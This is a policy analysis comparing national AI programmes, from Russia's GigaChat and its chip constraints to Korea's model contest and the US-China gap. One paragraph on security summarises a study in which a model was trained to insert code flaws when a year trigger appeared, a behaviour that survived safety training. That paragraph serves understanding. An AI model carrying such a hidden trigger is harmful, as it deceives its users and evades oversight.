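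Gref estimated in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which he thought were another six months behind American ones (Kommersant, *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*). Sber's test results roughly support his estimate of the gap with Chinese models. Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, was more optimistic and put the gap with the leading models, which he didn't name, at six to eight months (Prime, *Глава Минцифры оценил базовый функционал российских ИИ-моделей*, 2026).

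### Papers and research on general AI

Sber and its partner institute AIRI published 440 scientific papers in 2025, according to the AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026). About half appeared in leading international journals and conferences, which is reasonable evidence that Russian researchers take part in international science despite the war.

The total is a much weaker measure of the work's importance, because a minor improvement to a credit-scoring program counts as one paper, and so would a new way for AI to keep learning. Citations, or foreign laboratories adopting a Russian method, would be better evidence. The announcement doesn't describe any of the papers as research on general AI.

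Some of AIRI's work is relevant to general AI anyway. Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads the institute's group on adaptive agents, co-wrote a 2024 paper on XLand-MiniGrid, a simulator that generates huge numbers of small puzzles. An agent has to discover the rules of each puzzle by trial and error. The simulator is a research tool for studying how AI learns unfamiliar tasks, not a general agent. Sber has also built a robot called Green, controlled by GigaChat, and says the robot is taking its first steps. Sber's announcement gives no test results.

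### Chips under sanctions

Nvidia left Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to the country. Russian factories can mass-produce only chips with 90–180 nanometre features, according to the Chinese commentary *消失的大国* (Huxiu, 2026). That technology is about two decades old. All the AI servers that Russian companies assemble therefore run on foreign processors, according to *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (CNews, 2026).

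Some advanced chips still reach Russia despite the ban. The GigaChat team ran GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on the public leaderboard MERA using 32 Nvidia H100s, a chip that went on sale after the ban. But Kommersant's *На сложных облаках* reports a shortage of the powerful processors needed to train large models, though there are enough entry-level ones. At one cloud provider, use of graphics processors rose by 507% in a year, but the most popular was the A4000, a modest workstation card. Most customers were adding existing AI to their businesses.

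The IT company T1 estimates that commercial data centres in Russia use the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020, and that other companies have the equivalent of about 8,000 on their own premises. CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026), which reports these figures, doesn't make clear whether they include Sber's and Yandex's own clusters.

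Together, 18,000 A100s have a top speed of about 5.6 exaflops at 16-bit precision, the same as 5,700 H100s. The American company xAI opened its Colossus cluster in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, nearly 18 times as much computing power. Several Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026, in addition to the chips they already had. Yandex's Chervonenkis, long Russia's highest-ranked supercomputer, has 1,592 A100s.

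### Could Russia train a frontier model?

A common estimate of the compute needed for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters used per token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 stands for two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct it. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* gives 14 trillion tokens for that model, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. immers.cloud's *gigachat3 702b a36b preview* gives more than 20 trillion tokens, which would raise the result to at least 4.3 × 10²⁴.

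The comparison with a frontier model depends on these assumptions:

- The model needs 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in China's draft export rules. The largest American models have probably used more.
- Russia has 18,000 A100s or their equivalent, and all of them work on this model.
- Each chip can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice.
- Nothing breaks, and the developers need no trial runs.

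The training time is then

$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{18{,}000 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 17 months. The same chips could train GigaChat 3 Ultra in 16 days.

The number of chips is the weakest assumption. Russian customers spent about 60 billion roubles (roughly $700 million) on AI servers in 2025, by the higher of two estimates that CNews reports. If they had spent it all on eight-H200 servers at roughly $300,000 each, the price Chinese buyers paid on the unofficial market that autumn, they would have got almost 19,000 H200s, more than three times T1's total. They certainly bought many cheaper chips too and probably paid more because of sanctions, but T1's estimate may still be much too low. Adding all those H200s would cut the training time to about four months.

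Even in that optimistic case, every owner would have to give up its chips for one project, and engineers would have to connect them. There is no evidence that the Russian state has the kind of central control this would require. Gref also points out that successful developers run many experiments in parallel, so having enough compute for one training run would not let Russia keep up.

### People and money

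In December 2022 Shadaev told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of IT companies' workforce, had left Russia that year and not returned. There is no reliable figure for AI researchers, but few people know how to train a very large model, so the loss could be more serious than the total suggests.

Companies have left too. Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that in 2025 agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing power worth billions of dollars.

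A Yandex manager, Valery Stromov, said that investment in Western models was 20–30 times that in Alice AI, according to ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода*. Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia* reports that the national strategy aims to raise AI investment from 123 billion roubles in 2022 to 850 billion by 2030. At 80 roubles to the dollar, the target is about $11 billion, close to what Microsoft alone planned to put into OpenAI in 2023. Private money is probably a small part of the investment. One Russian manufacturer estimates that the public sector bought 50–60% of the AI servers sold in 2025, and the state owns a majority of Sber.

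### Weak institutions or too few chips?

The economist Aleksei Kiselev thinks Russia's main problem is political. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Kiselev (2026) argues that investors will not risk money on new technology where courts can't protect them and powerful people can seize a successful company. He recalls that Loren Graham, an American historian of Russian science, told a 2016 forum in St Petersburg that Russians wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning the products of innovation without secure property, independent courts and political competition. Kiselev cites Iran as a warning, since members of the elite there took over the technology companies that had grown up in the 2010s.

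This convincingly explains why Russia has so little private investment and why founders such as Volozh build their companies elsewhere. Kiselev's broader claim, that countries ruled by a small circle are destined for technological stagnation, is less convincing because Chinese companies are close to the frontier under one-party rule. He himself describes DeepSeek as changing the world economy.

Russia's record also complicates his argument. In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model that was then one of the world's largest open-weight language models. Yandex had trained it for 65 days on 800 A100s. Russian institutions were already weak by that time, so the loss of chips and people since the invasion must explain part of the later decline. Gref goes further and says Russia is behind only in computing capacity, but he has an interest in this explanation because it puts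 the blame outside his bank.

Sber and the Kremlin counter talk of Russian backwardness by stressing that Russia builds its own AI. Kirill Solntsev, a Sber executive, told Gateway to Russia that the country is one of the few that develop their own foundation models. Putin said that Russia is one of three countries able to build their own AI for sensitive uses such as government and defence, according to Dnes.bg's *Руският изкуствен интелект изостава, но имал отлични "традиционни ценности"*. Solntsev's claim is reasonable, but Putin's is doubtful because Russia's economy ministry lists several other countries with their own AI. Neither claim answers Kiselev, because a country can have its own models and still fall further behind.

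If Russian developers got a large supply of chips and still didn't catch up, Kiselev's explanation would look much stronger.

### Chinese models and chips

Russian companies already use Chinese AI on a large scale. Customers of the cloud provider MTS used about 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). The total is approximate, since the figures for three models alone add up to 434 billion. On Yandex's platform, Qwen and DeepSeek account for more than a third of all tokens.

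For ordinary uses, these models can make up most of the difference, because companies can run them on Russian servers. Frolov objects that foreign developers could stop publishing new versions, and that adapting an open model often damages its basic knowledge. The first risk is real, though a company could keep using the old version while it looked for a replacement.

Free Chinese models also make it harder for Russian developers to earn money. Shadaev admits that competing with them is very difficult, Interfax reports. His ministry wants to require sovereign or national models in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. Organisations that use a sovereign model could run a foreign one alongside it, which would let officials compare the two directly on real work. The requirement would also guarantee some demand for domestic models, even if they performed worse.

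Chinese chips would do more to help Russia build new models. Sber began testing them in September 2025, but Gref said in May 2026 that GigaChat did not yet use any, according to Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026). Developers have written most of their code for Nvidia's chips and would have to rewrite much of it. Chinese AI companies are also short of chips themselves. The state-owned bank VTB has partly got round the problem by setting up an AI centre in China, where it already uses Chinese chips, as RB.RU's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat* reports. Sber could do the same for GigaChat, but it would then depend on a foreign government for access to its own computers.

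## Do other governments aim at general AI or at having their own models?

Like Russia, many countries use foreign models while paying for some of their own. Japan, South Korea, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India all do this, mostly for reasons that have little to do with human-level AI. South Korea comes closest to having an AGI programme, because its government has ordered the creation of a national AGI institute.

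It helps to ask in each case whether a foreign open-weight model, perhaps with some extra training, would do the job as well.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build machines that could reason, and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. Early planners hoped for computers that could hold conversations and translate between languages. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the central function of such computers.

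The design combined logic programming with parallel hardware. In logic programming, a person writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps. For example, the facts might be that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Yumi's grandparent, the computer finds her parent, Ken, and then his parent, Aiko. If a match doesn't lead to an answer, it goes back and tries another. Many of these matches don't depend on each other, so hundreds of processors can work on them at once.

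To coordinate the processors, ICOT used a form of logic programming in which each rule has a condition attached. The machine checks the conditions of all the matching rules at the same time, commits to one rule whose condition holds, and drops the others. This is efficient, but the program can't go back to a rule it has dropped. When the first choice might be wrong, programmers had to write the search themselves, although automatic search had been one of the main attractions of logic programming.

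According to IPSJ, Japan's computing society, ICOT built five models of parallel inference machine, one of them with 512 processors, for about 54 billion yen over 11 years. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to $417 million and counts around 100 young engineers. One of ICOT's programs, a theorem prover, settled several open questions in algebra.

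The machines failed commercially because ordinary processors had improved so much by 1992 that customers had little reason to buy special ones. ICOT used a follow-up project to rewrite its programming language for standard computers, and the ministry gave the software away.

A deeper problem was that people had to write down the knowledge as rules. This is manageable for family trees, but nobody has done it for everything a person knows about kitchens or conversation. The methods that later succeeded learn from data instead, which ICOT's machines were not designed to do.

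The project had an institute, its own funding and a prototype that outsiders could inspect, so it would score well on the five marks. It still failed, because its planners chose the wrong approach to machine intelligence. A government that commits to a single theory of AGI today would take the same risk.

### Japan's current programmes

Japan's closest thing to an AGI goal today is in the Moonshot Research and Development Program, which the Cabinet Office started in 2020. The program's third goal is to have AI robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and act alongside people. Officials also want the robots to match or exceed human physical abilities, and they want automated systems that make scientific discoveries. A robot that did all this would come close to an embodied AGI, though the goal doesn't use that term.

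The milestone for 2030 is much softer, requiring that more than 90% of people should feel comfortable with the robots in particular situations. A survey could check this, but people may feel comfortable with a robot that isn't very intelligent.

Japan's current AI policy has more ordinary aims. In May 2025, parliament passed an AI promotion law that created an AI headquarters under the prime minister. The government's first basic plan, from December 2025, sets the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It emphasizes robots and manufacturing, where Japan is already strong.

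Some publicly funded work on language models depends little on having a domestic model to start from. NEDO, a Japanese state agency for industrial research, supported a project by the company ABEJA to continue training two existing models for business tasks, one with up to 50 billion parameters and one with up to 10 billion. In a later project sheet, NEDO describes ABEJA further training a language model to handle long documents, plan and use software tools. ABEJA has published Japanese versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the Japanese state has in effect accepted that a foreign model is good enough for this purpose.

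In 2024 Japan's National Institute of Informatics published a model with 172 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch, along with the training data. Researchers need the data as well as the weights to study how training affects a model.

In December 2025 Japanese media reported a much larger plan for the industry ministry to provide about 1 trillion yen ($6 billion) over five years for a domestic foundation model. The main purpose was to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies, and robots were an important intended use. An adapted version of Qwen, a Chinese model, could control a robot, but using it would not reduce that dependence.

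### South Korea's elimination contest

The South Korean government is choosing its national models through a contest. The Ministry of Science and ICT began the project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. The state supplies them with chips and data, reviews the goals every six months, and drops teams during the contest.

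The first cut, in January 2026, was based partly on originality. Teams had to train their models from scratch, and the ministry dropped Naver because it had built on foreign models, as The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports. NC AI was also eliminated. The ministry then offered an extra place, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that no company would say it would reapply. The start-up Motif Technologies eventually took the place.

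So the rules exclude adapted foreign models, however good they are. That makes sense only if the government is paying partly for the ability to train a model.

In August, the ministry used five sets of scores to make the second cut. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the full results.

| Part of the score | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
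|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of outside tests | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Tests by a Korean state agency, including mathematics, Korean and safety | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
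| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, even though it said Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the outside index and was the best from any country except the United States and China. The second vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained that Motif did less well on usability and practical application, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

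Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores. The company also argued that ordinary users might prefer a famous company's model if they knew who had made it. The complaint is fair, since hiding the names would have been easy. But the experts, who had days of written answers and interviews to consider, also ranked Motif last.

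The way the ministry converted index scores into contest points mattered at least as much, because it determined which team was eliminated. Only an index score of 100 would have earned the full 25 points, so Motif's 16.4-point lead over LG on the index shrank to 4.1 points in the contest. The ministry could instead have given the best team all 25 points and the others a proportional share. Neither method is obviously right, but under the second LG would have finished last, with just under 78 points against about 79 for Motif.

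The experts could also give up to 15 of their 35 points for a team's effects on the wider economy and its plans to contribute. A contest to find the most capable model would be unlikely to include these criteria, so the project is partly industrial policy.

### From a contest to one frontier project

By the autumn, the government doubted that the contest could reach its target. Ryu said officials and companies agreed that competition had changed since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The companies told him catching up would mean pooling resources instead of splitting them between rivals.

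The state will invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in the new project in exchange for shares. About 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the remaining 800 billion is for training data. Companies must match the state's investment with private money.

The ministry raised its support from about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips to about 1,000 in the second half of 2026, and Ryu gives the figure as 1,000 for each company. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 B200s would take about three and a half years to do a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in China's draft export rules. Ten thousand B200s would take about four months, and Vera Rubin chips are faster.

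Ryu's aim is more modest than the word "frontier" implies. At a press conference in October, he said it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). He wants South Korea to have a model nearly as good as the best Chinese ones, and he describes such a model as a national security asset. Many of those Chinese models are open-weight, so South Korea could download them for free, but it plans to spend billions on developing its own model of similar quality.

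Training its own model could still be worthwhile for a country if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, or if the army and the electricity grid couldn't safely use them. For most companies and schools, a downloaded Chinese model would be enough.

South Korean critics have focused on the overlap between the two projects. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, which would leave the contest's winners without a purpose. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that industry doesn't always need a huge model and may care more about cost, speed and security. Bae is probably right about industry, but his argument also weakens the case for requiring every model in the contest to be Korean from the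 start.

Both projects are still going ahead. The third stage of the contest is under way, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027. According to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, the ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier project as soon as parliament passed the budget and to choose the recipients at about the same time as the finalists.

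Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (Korea Times, 2026) reports 9.4 trillion won for AI, the same total that the ministry proposed in September. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that the proposal allocated 5.6 trillion won to leading models and technology. Parliament therefore probably approved the frontier project largely unchanged.

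The public will see a cheaper part of the policy first. On 15 December, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch chatbots and agents that use domestic models and are open to everyone in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The 2027 proposal included 250 billion won for this service, enough for about 10 million users a day. Foreign open-weight models could also power it.

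### A Korean institute for superintelligence

The clearest official commitment to AGI is in the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), South Korea's AI action plan for 2026–2028. The plan describes a competition to build AGI that learns and reasons by itself and approaches human-level general intelligence. Under the plan, the science ministry is to open an institute, provisionally called the National Superintelligence Institute, by the end of 2026.

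The institute would work full-time on AGI and other technologies that could change the balance of power in AI. According to the plan, such research in Korea is too scattered, with universities and laboratories each doing small amounts on their own. The plan calls for the state to take direct responsibility for this research over the long term, and for the institute to have independence, money and new laws.

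They also say that American programmes, including the National AI Research Resource, form part of an "AGI Manhattan Project". That description fits the Resource poorly, because it mostly gives academics access to computers and data.

A downloaded model would not replace this institute, whose purpose is to develop technology that doesn't exist yet. But the institute is only one of 99 tasks in the action plan, which also aims for first place in robots and other "physical AI" by 2030. Published breakdowns of the 2027 budget show no money for the institute, and there is no sign yet that it has opened.

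The plan also calls for at least 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, under government leadership. If officials gave the institute a large share of these chips, South Korea would have a stronger claim to having an AGI programme than China does, based on public evidence.

### The European Union

In 2013 the European Commission chose to fund the Human Brain Project as a flagship, with a planned cost of about €1 billion over ten years. The neuroscientist Henry Markram wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer, starting from detailed models of single neurons. The project's aims were better brain science and medicine, and new kinds of computer. The Commission did not present it as an AGI programme.

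In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project. They thought its approach was too narrow and its management poor. Mediators agreed with much of the criticism, and the project replaced its leadership and shifted its focus to shared tools for researchers.

The EU contributed €406 million to the Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023. The project produced a detailed brain atlas, a research platform called EBRAINS and two large brain-inspired computers, but no simulated human brain. A detailed simulation needs measurements of how billions of neurons connect and behave. Nobody had those measurements, and more computing power could not make up for the missing knowledge, as had also happened in the Fifth Generation project.

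In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI that matches human abilities. It wants up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, partly so that Europeans can train such models. It hopes to raise €20 billion for the gigafactories from public and private sources.

This forecast about technology is used to justify a building programme. The gigafactories would be useful even if AGI never came, because they would also serve companies that want to run existing models. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by the summer of 2025, but the formal competition missed its original date later that year.

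Existing EU model projects are far smaller. OpenEuroLLM, which is building open models for European languages, has a budget of €37.4 million, little more than 1% of what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier project. Another team trained EuroLLM-22B, which covers all 24 official EU languages, from scratch on a public supercomputer in Barcelona. The Commission has also offered computing time to a team that can build a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The parameter target is easy to check but is a poor measure of a model's ability.

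The EU has less control over AI development than any of the four countries. The Commission can offer money and time on shared supercomputers, but member states and companies have to provide most of the rest, and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, is a private French company. An adapted foreign model would often be enough for translation or office work, but it would do less for officials who want European researchers to know how to train models or who fear losing access to American services.

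### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has only about 11 million people, but it has plenty of money and energy, and its government can make decisions quickly. Its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 sets the goal of becoming a world leader in AI, with uses in energy, transport, tourism, health and government. The strategy doesn't list AGI as a goal.

The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council, develops the Falcon models. Falcon 180B was one of the strongest open-weight models when it was released in September 2023. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. By the formula used above for GigaChat, that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly more than the lower estimate for Sber's much later GigaChat 3 Ultra.

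The institute did not keep up that pace. Its main releases in 2024 and 2025 had 34 billion parameters or fewer and were meant to be cheap to run. This is a reasonable way to get people to use its models, but a poor way to reach the frontier. In 2024, the research council set up a foundation with $300 million to promote Falcon. The government publishes no budget for general AI.

Abu Dhabi also founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019. In September 2025 the university released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting a foreign model had produced good results, but the university built the successor, released in January 2026, on a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained itself. This let it publish its data and training methods as well as the weights, and call the system fully sovereign.

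The UAE has its own models, Falcon and K2, but it depends on American chips and needs licences from the American government to import the best ones. That government could therefore delay the next versions of both models. In November 2025 it allowed the Abu Dhabi company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42 is also building a huge data-centre campus where OpenAI will be an important customer.

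Abu Dhabi has another way to benefit from AGI. Its investment company MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI. If either company built AGI, the emirate would share in the profits, though it would not control the system.

### India

India has put most of its public effort into cheap access to computing power. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The electronics and IT ministry runs the mission, which has no AGI goal. The money covers models, computing, datasets, skills training, start-ups and safety.

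Private data centres own most of the chips and offer them at agreed prices, and the state pays part of the bill for approved users. The pool had grown to more than 38,000 chips by early 2026, at an average price of about 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour. This arrangement helps many small users, whereas a government racing to AGI would reserve the chips for one or two teams.

Some companies do get priority. In April 2025 the ministry chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a model for Indian languages and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one uses about 10 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 7 × 10²³ calculations, less than 1% of the threshold in China's draft rules.

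The ministry also backs BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay. BharatGen has nearly 1,000 crore rupees in funding and hopes to build models with up to a trillion parameters, though its first models are much smaller.

Indian officials argue against competing to build the most advanced models. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at Davos in January 2026 that models with 20–50 billion parameters could do almost 95% of the work. The finance ministry's *Economic Survey* from the same month also favours small models for specific uses over a costly race to build larger ones. Both positions fit India's aim of providing AI for farmers, clinics and government offices, but neither settles how India would respond if AGI proved possible and hard to copy.

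Sarvam's earlier work suggests that adapting an existing model would serve many of these uses. Sarvam-M, which the company built from a Mistral model, was better than the original at Indian languages. A model trained from scratch can have a vocabulary designed for Indian scripts, which breaks words into fewer pieces and so makes answers cheaper, but developers can also change the vocabulary of an adapted model.

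### When is a domestic model worth the cost?

Privacy and culture are among the weaker reasons to train a model from scratch, though supporters of sovereign AI often raise them first. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records abroad. Extra training can make such a model better at Korean law or Hindi grammar and change many of its answers on history and politics.

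Security is a better reason for a state to want its own model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A foreign developer could hide something similar in published weights, and users might never find the trigger. A domestic developer can also make mistakes or train on poisoned data, but the state can inspect its records and question its staff.

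A country can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it would gradually fall behind if it lost access to new versions. Engineers who had trained a model from scratch could then respond faster than engineers who had only adapted one, because they would already know how to prepare data and keep thousands of chips working together. This skill is probably the most valuable result of South Korea's contest, and Motif still has it after its elimination.

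The main objection to a sovereign model is that it can be expensive and still leave a country dependent on foreign technology. All five governments rely heavily on American chips, and an expensive model may be mediocre within a year. If officials then require schools and hospitals to use it, as Russia plans to do with its registered models, the public bears the expense and also gets worse services.

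For most countries, this is a reason to spend fairly little on training models from scratch and to make wide use of adapted foreign ones. Spending on South Korea's scale is much harder to justify while good open-weight models remain available. The requirement for matching private money is a useful safeguard, because companies must decide whether to risk their own funds on the project.

None of these governments has a complete AGI programme by the five marks. South Korea has the most ambitious plans, but the institute with the AGI mission is separate from the project with the funding.

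| Mark | Japan | South Korea | European Union | UAE | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Self-learning robots by 2050; AGI not named | AGI named as the work of a planned institute | AGI named as a forecast | Leadership in using AI | Access to AI and models for Indian languages |
| Dedicated institution | None today; ICOT in the 1980s | Superintelligence institute due by the end of 2026 | None | None; two state-backed centres work on large models | None |
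| Earmarked money | Moonshot grants for robots | 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model; no known sum for the institute | €20 billion sought for gigafactories | No published sum | About $1.25 billion for AI in general |
| Central control | Grants to companies and universities | Ministry allocates chips and will hold shares | Divided between the Commission, states and companies | Strong over its own institutes, but chips need American licences | Subsidised chips for many users |
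| Checkable milestone | Public comfort with robots by 2030 | 95% of leading models' performance, now in doubt | A model with 400 billion parameters | None for AGI | Working models, but no AGI test |
| Would a foreign open-weight model do? | Yes for business tools, no for independence | Yes for public chatbots, no for the institute | Often for daily use, less so for keeping skills | Mostly, as the first K2 Think showed | For many uses, after adaptation |

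## How do these programmes affect rivalry between states?

Most governments with their own models are trying to keep up with the United States and China, which are only months apart on most published tests. A gap that small is hard to measure, and people can use it to argue for opposite policies. American officials may think their country is about to lose its lead, while Chinese officials may think theirs keeps falling just short of catching up.

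### The gap in months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. This gap between release methods is also a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States, because the leading open-weight models in this period were Chinese and the leading closed ones American.

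Epoch uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than it. The gap for each day was the time since that date, and these daily gaps averaged four months.

The rule for "clearly better" favours the open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the gap grew to six months.

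Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, scored 159.4. That gap is close to the period's average of 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and American companies don't always release their best models. The index covers only what finished models can do, so two countries could be four months apart on it and much further apart in the chips and staff they have for building the next model.

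The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a similar estimate for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It also had the models attack a simulated company network by themselves, an attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

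On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro must therefore be more than seven months behind on long attacks, so AISI's headline range understates how far behind it is.

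The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from short tasks, because it has only a few such networks.

Two later comparisons appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and both have somewhat larger gaps than the May estimate.

| Estimate | What the models had to do | How far open-weight models trailed |
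|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many public tests, combined in an index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | A 32-step attack on a network | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2), more than 7 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
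| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking tests, combined in an index | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |

A lag in months is a poor guide to a difference in ability when progress comes in jumps. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate could not predict when open-weight models would match them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in tests by the British and American governments but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The gap in hacking ability may therefore have widened since July, but the tests differ too much to be sure.

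The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness. Distillation lets a developer follow a leader closely at low cost, but it is a poor way to overtake because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

### American export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI development with export controls on advanced chips. A company needs an American licence to sell China chips above a certain performance level, even if a foreign factory made them with American tools. Other rules restrict the sale of equipment for making such chips.

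The first version of the US export controls restricted only chips that were both fast and quick at exchanging data with each other. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, which had slower connections, and could sell it to China legally until the US government tightened the rules a year after introducing them. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s. Because the first rules allowed these chips, R1 is weaker evidence that export controls can't work than many people thought in January 2025.

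The controls seem to limit the size of Chinese training runs. In public data, the largest American run of 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the largest Chinese run was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). The American run was about 33 times as large.

The difference in ability was much smaller. Grok 4 scores 147.4 on Epoch's index and Qwen3-Max scores 144.9. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scores 148.2, even though it used only about 1% as much compute by Epoch's rough estimates. Better methods can make up for a lot of missing compute. But American companies can copy these methods, especially when Chinese laboratories publish them, and they still have more chips for further experiments.

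Money also explains part of the difference. Luong writes that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China is $98 billion. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without export controls.

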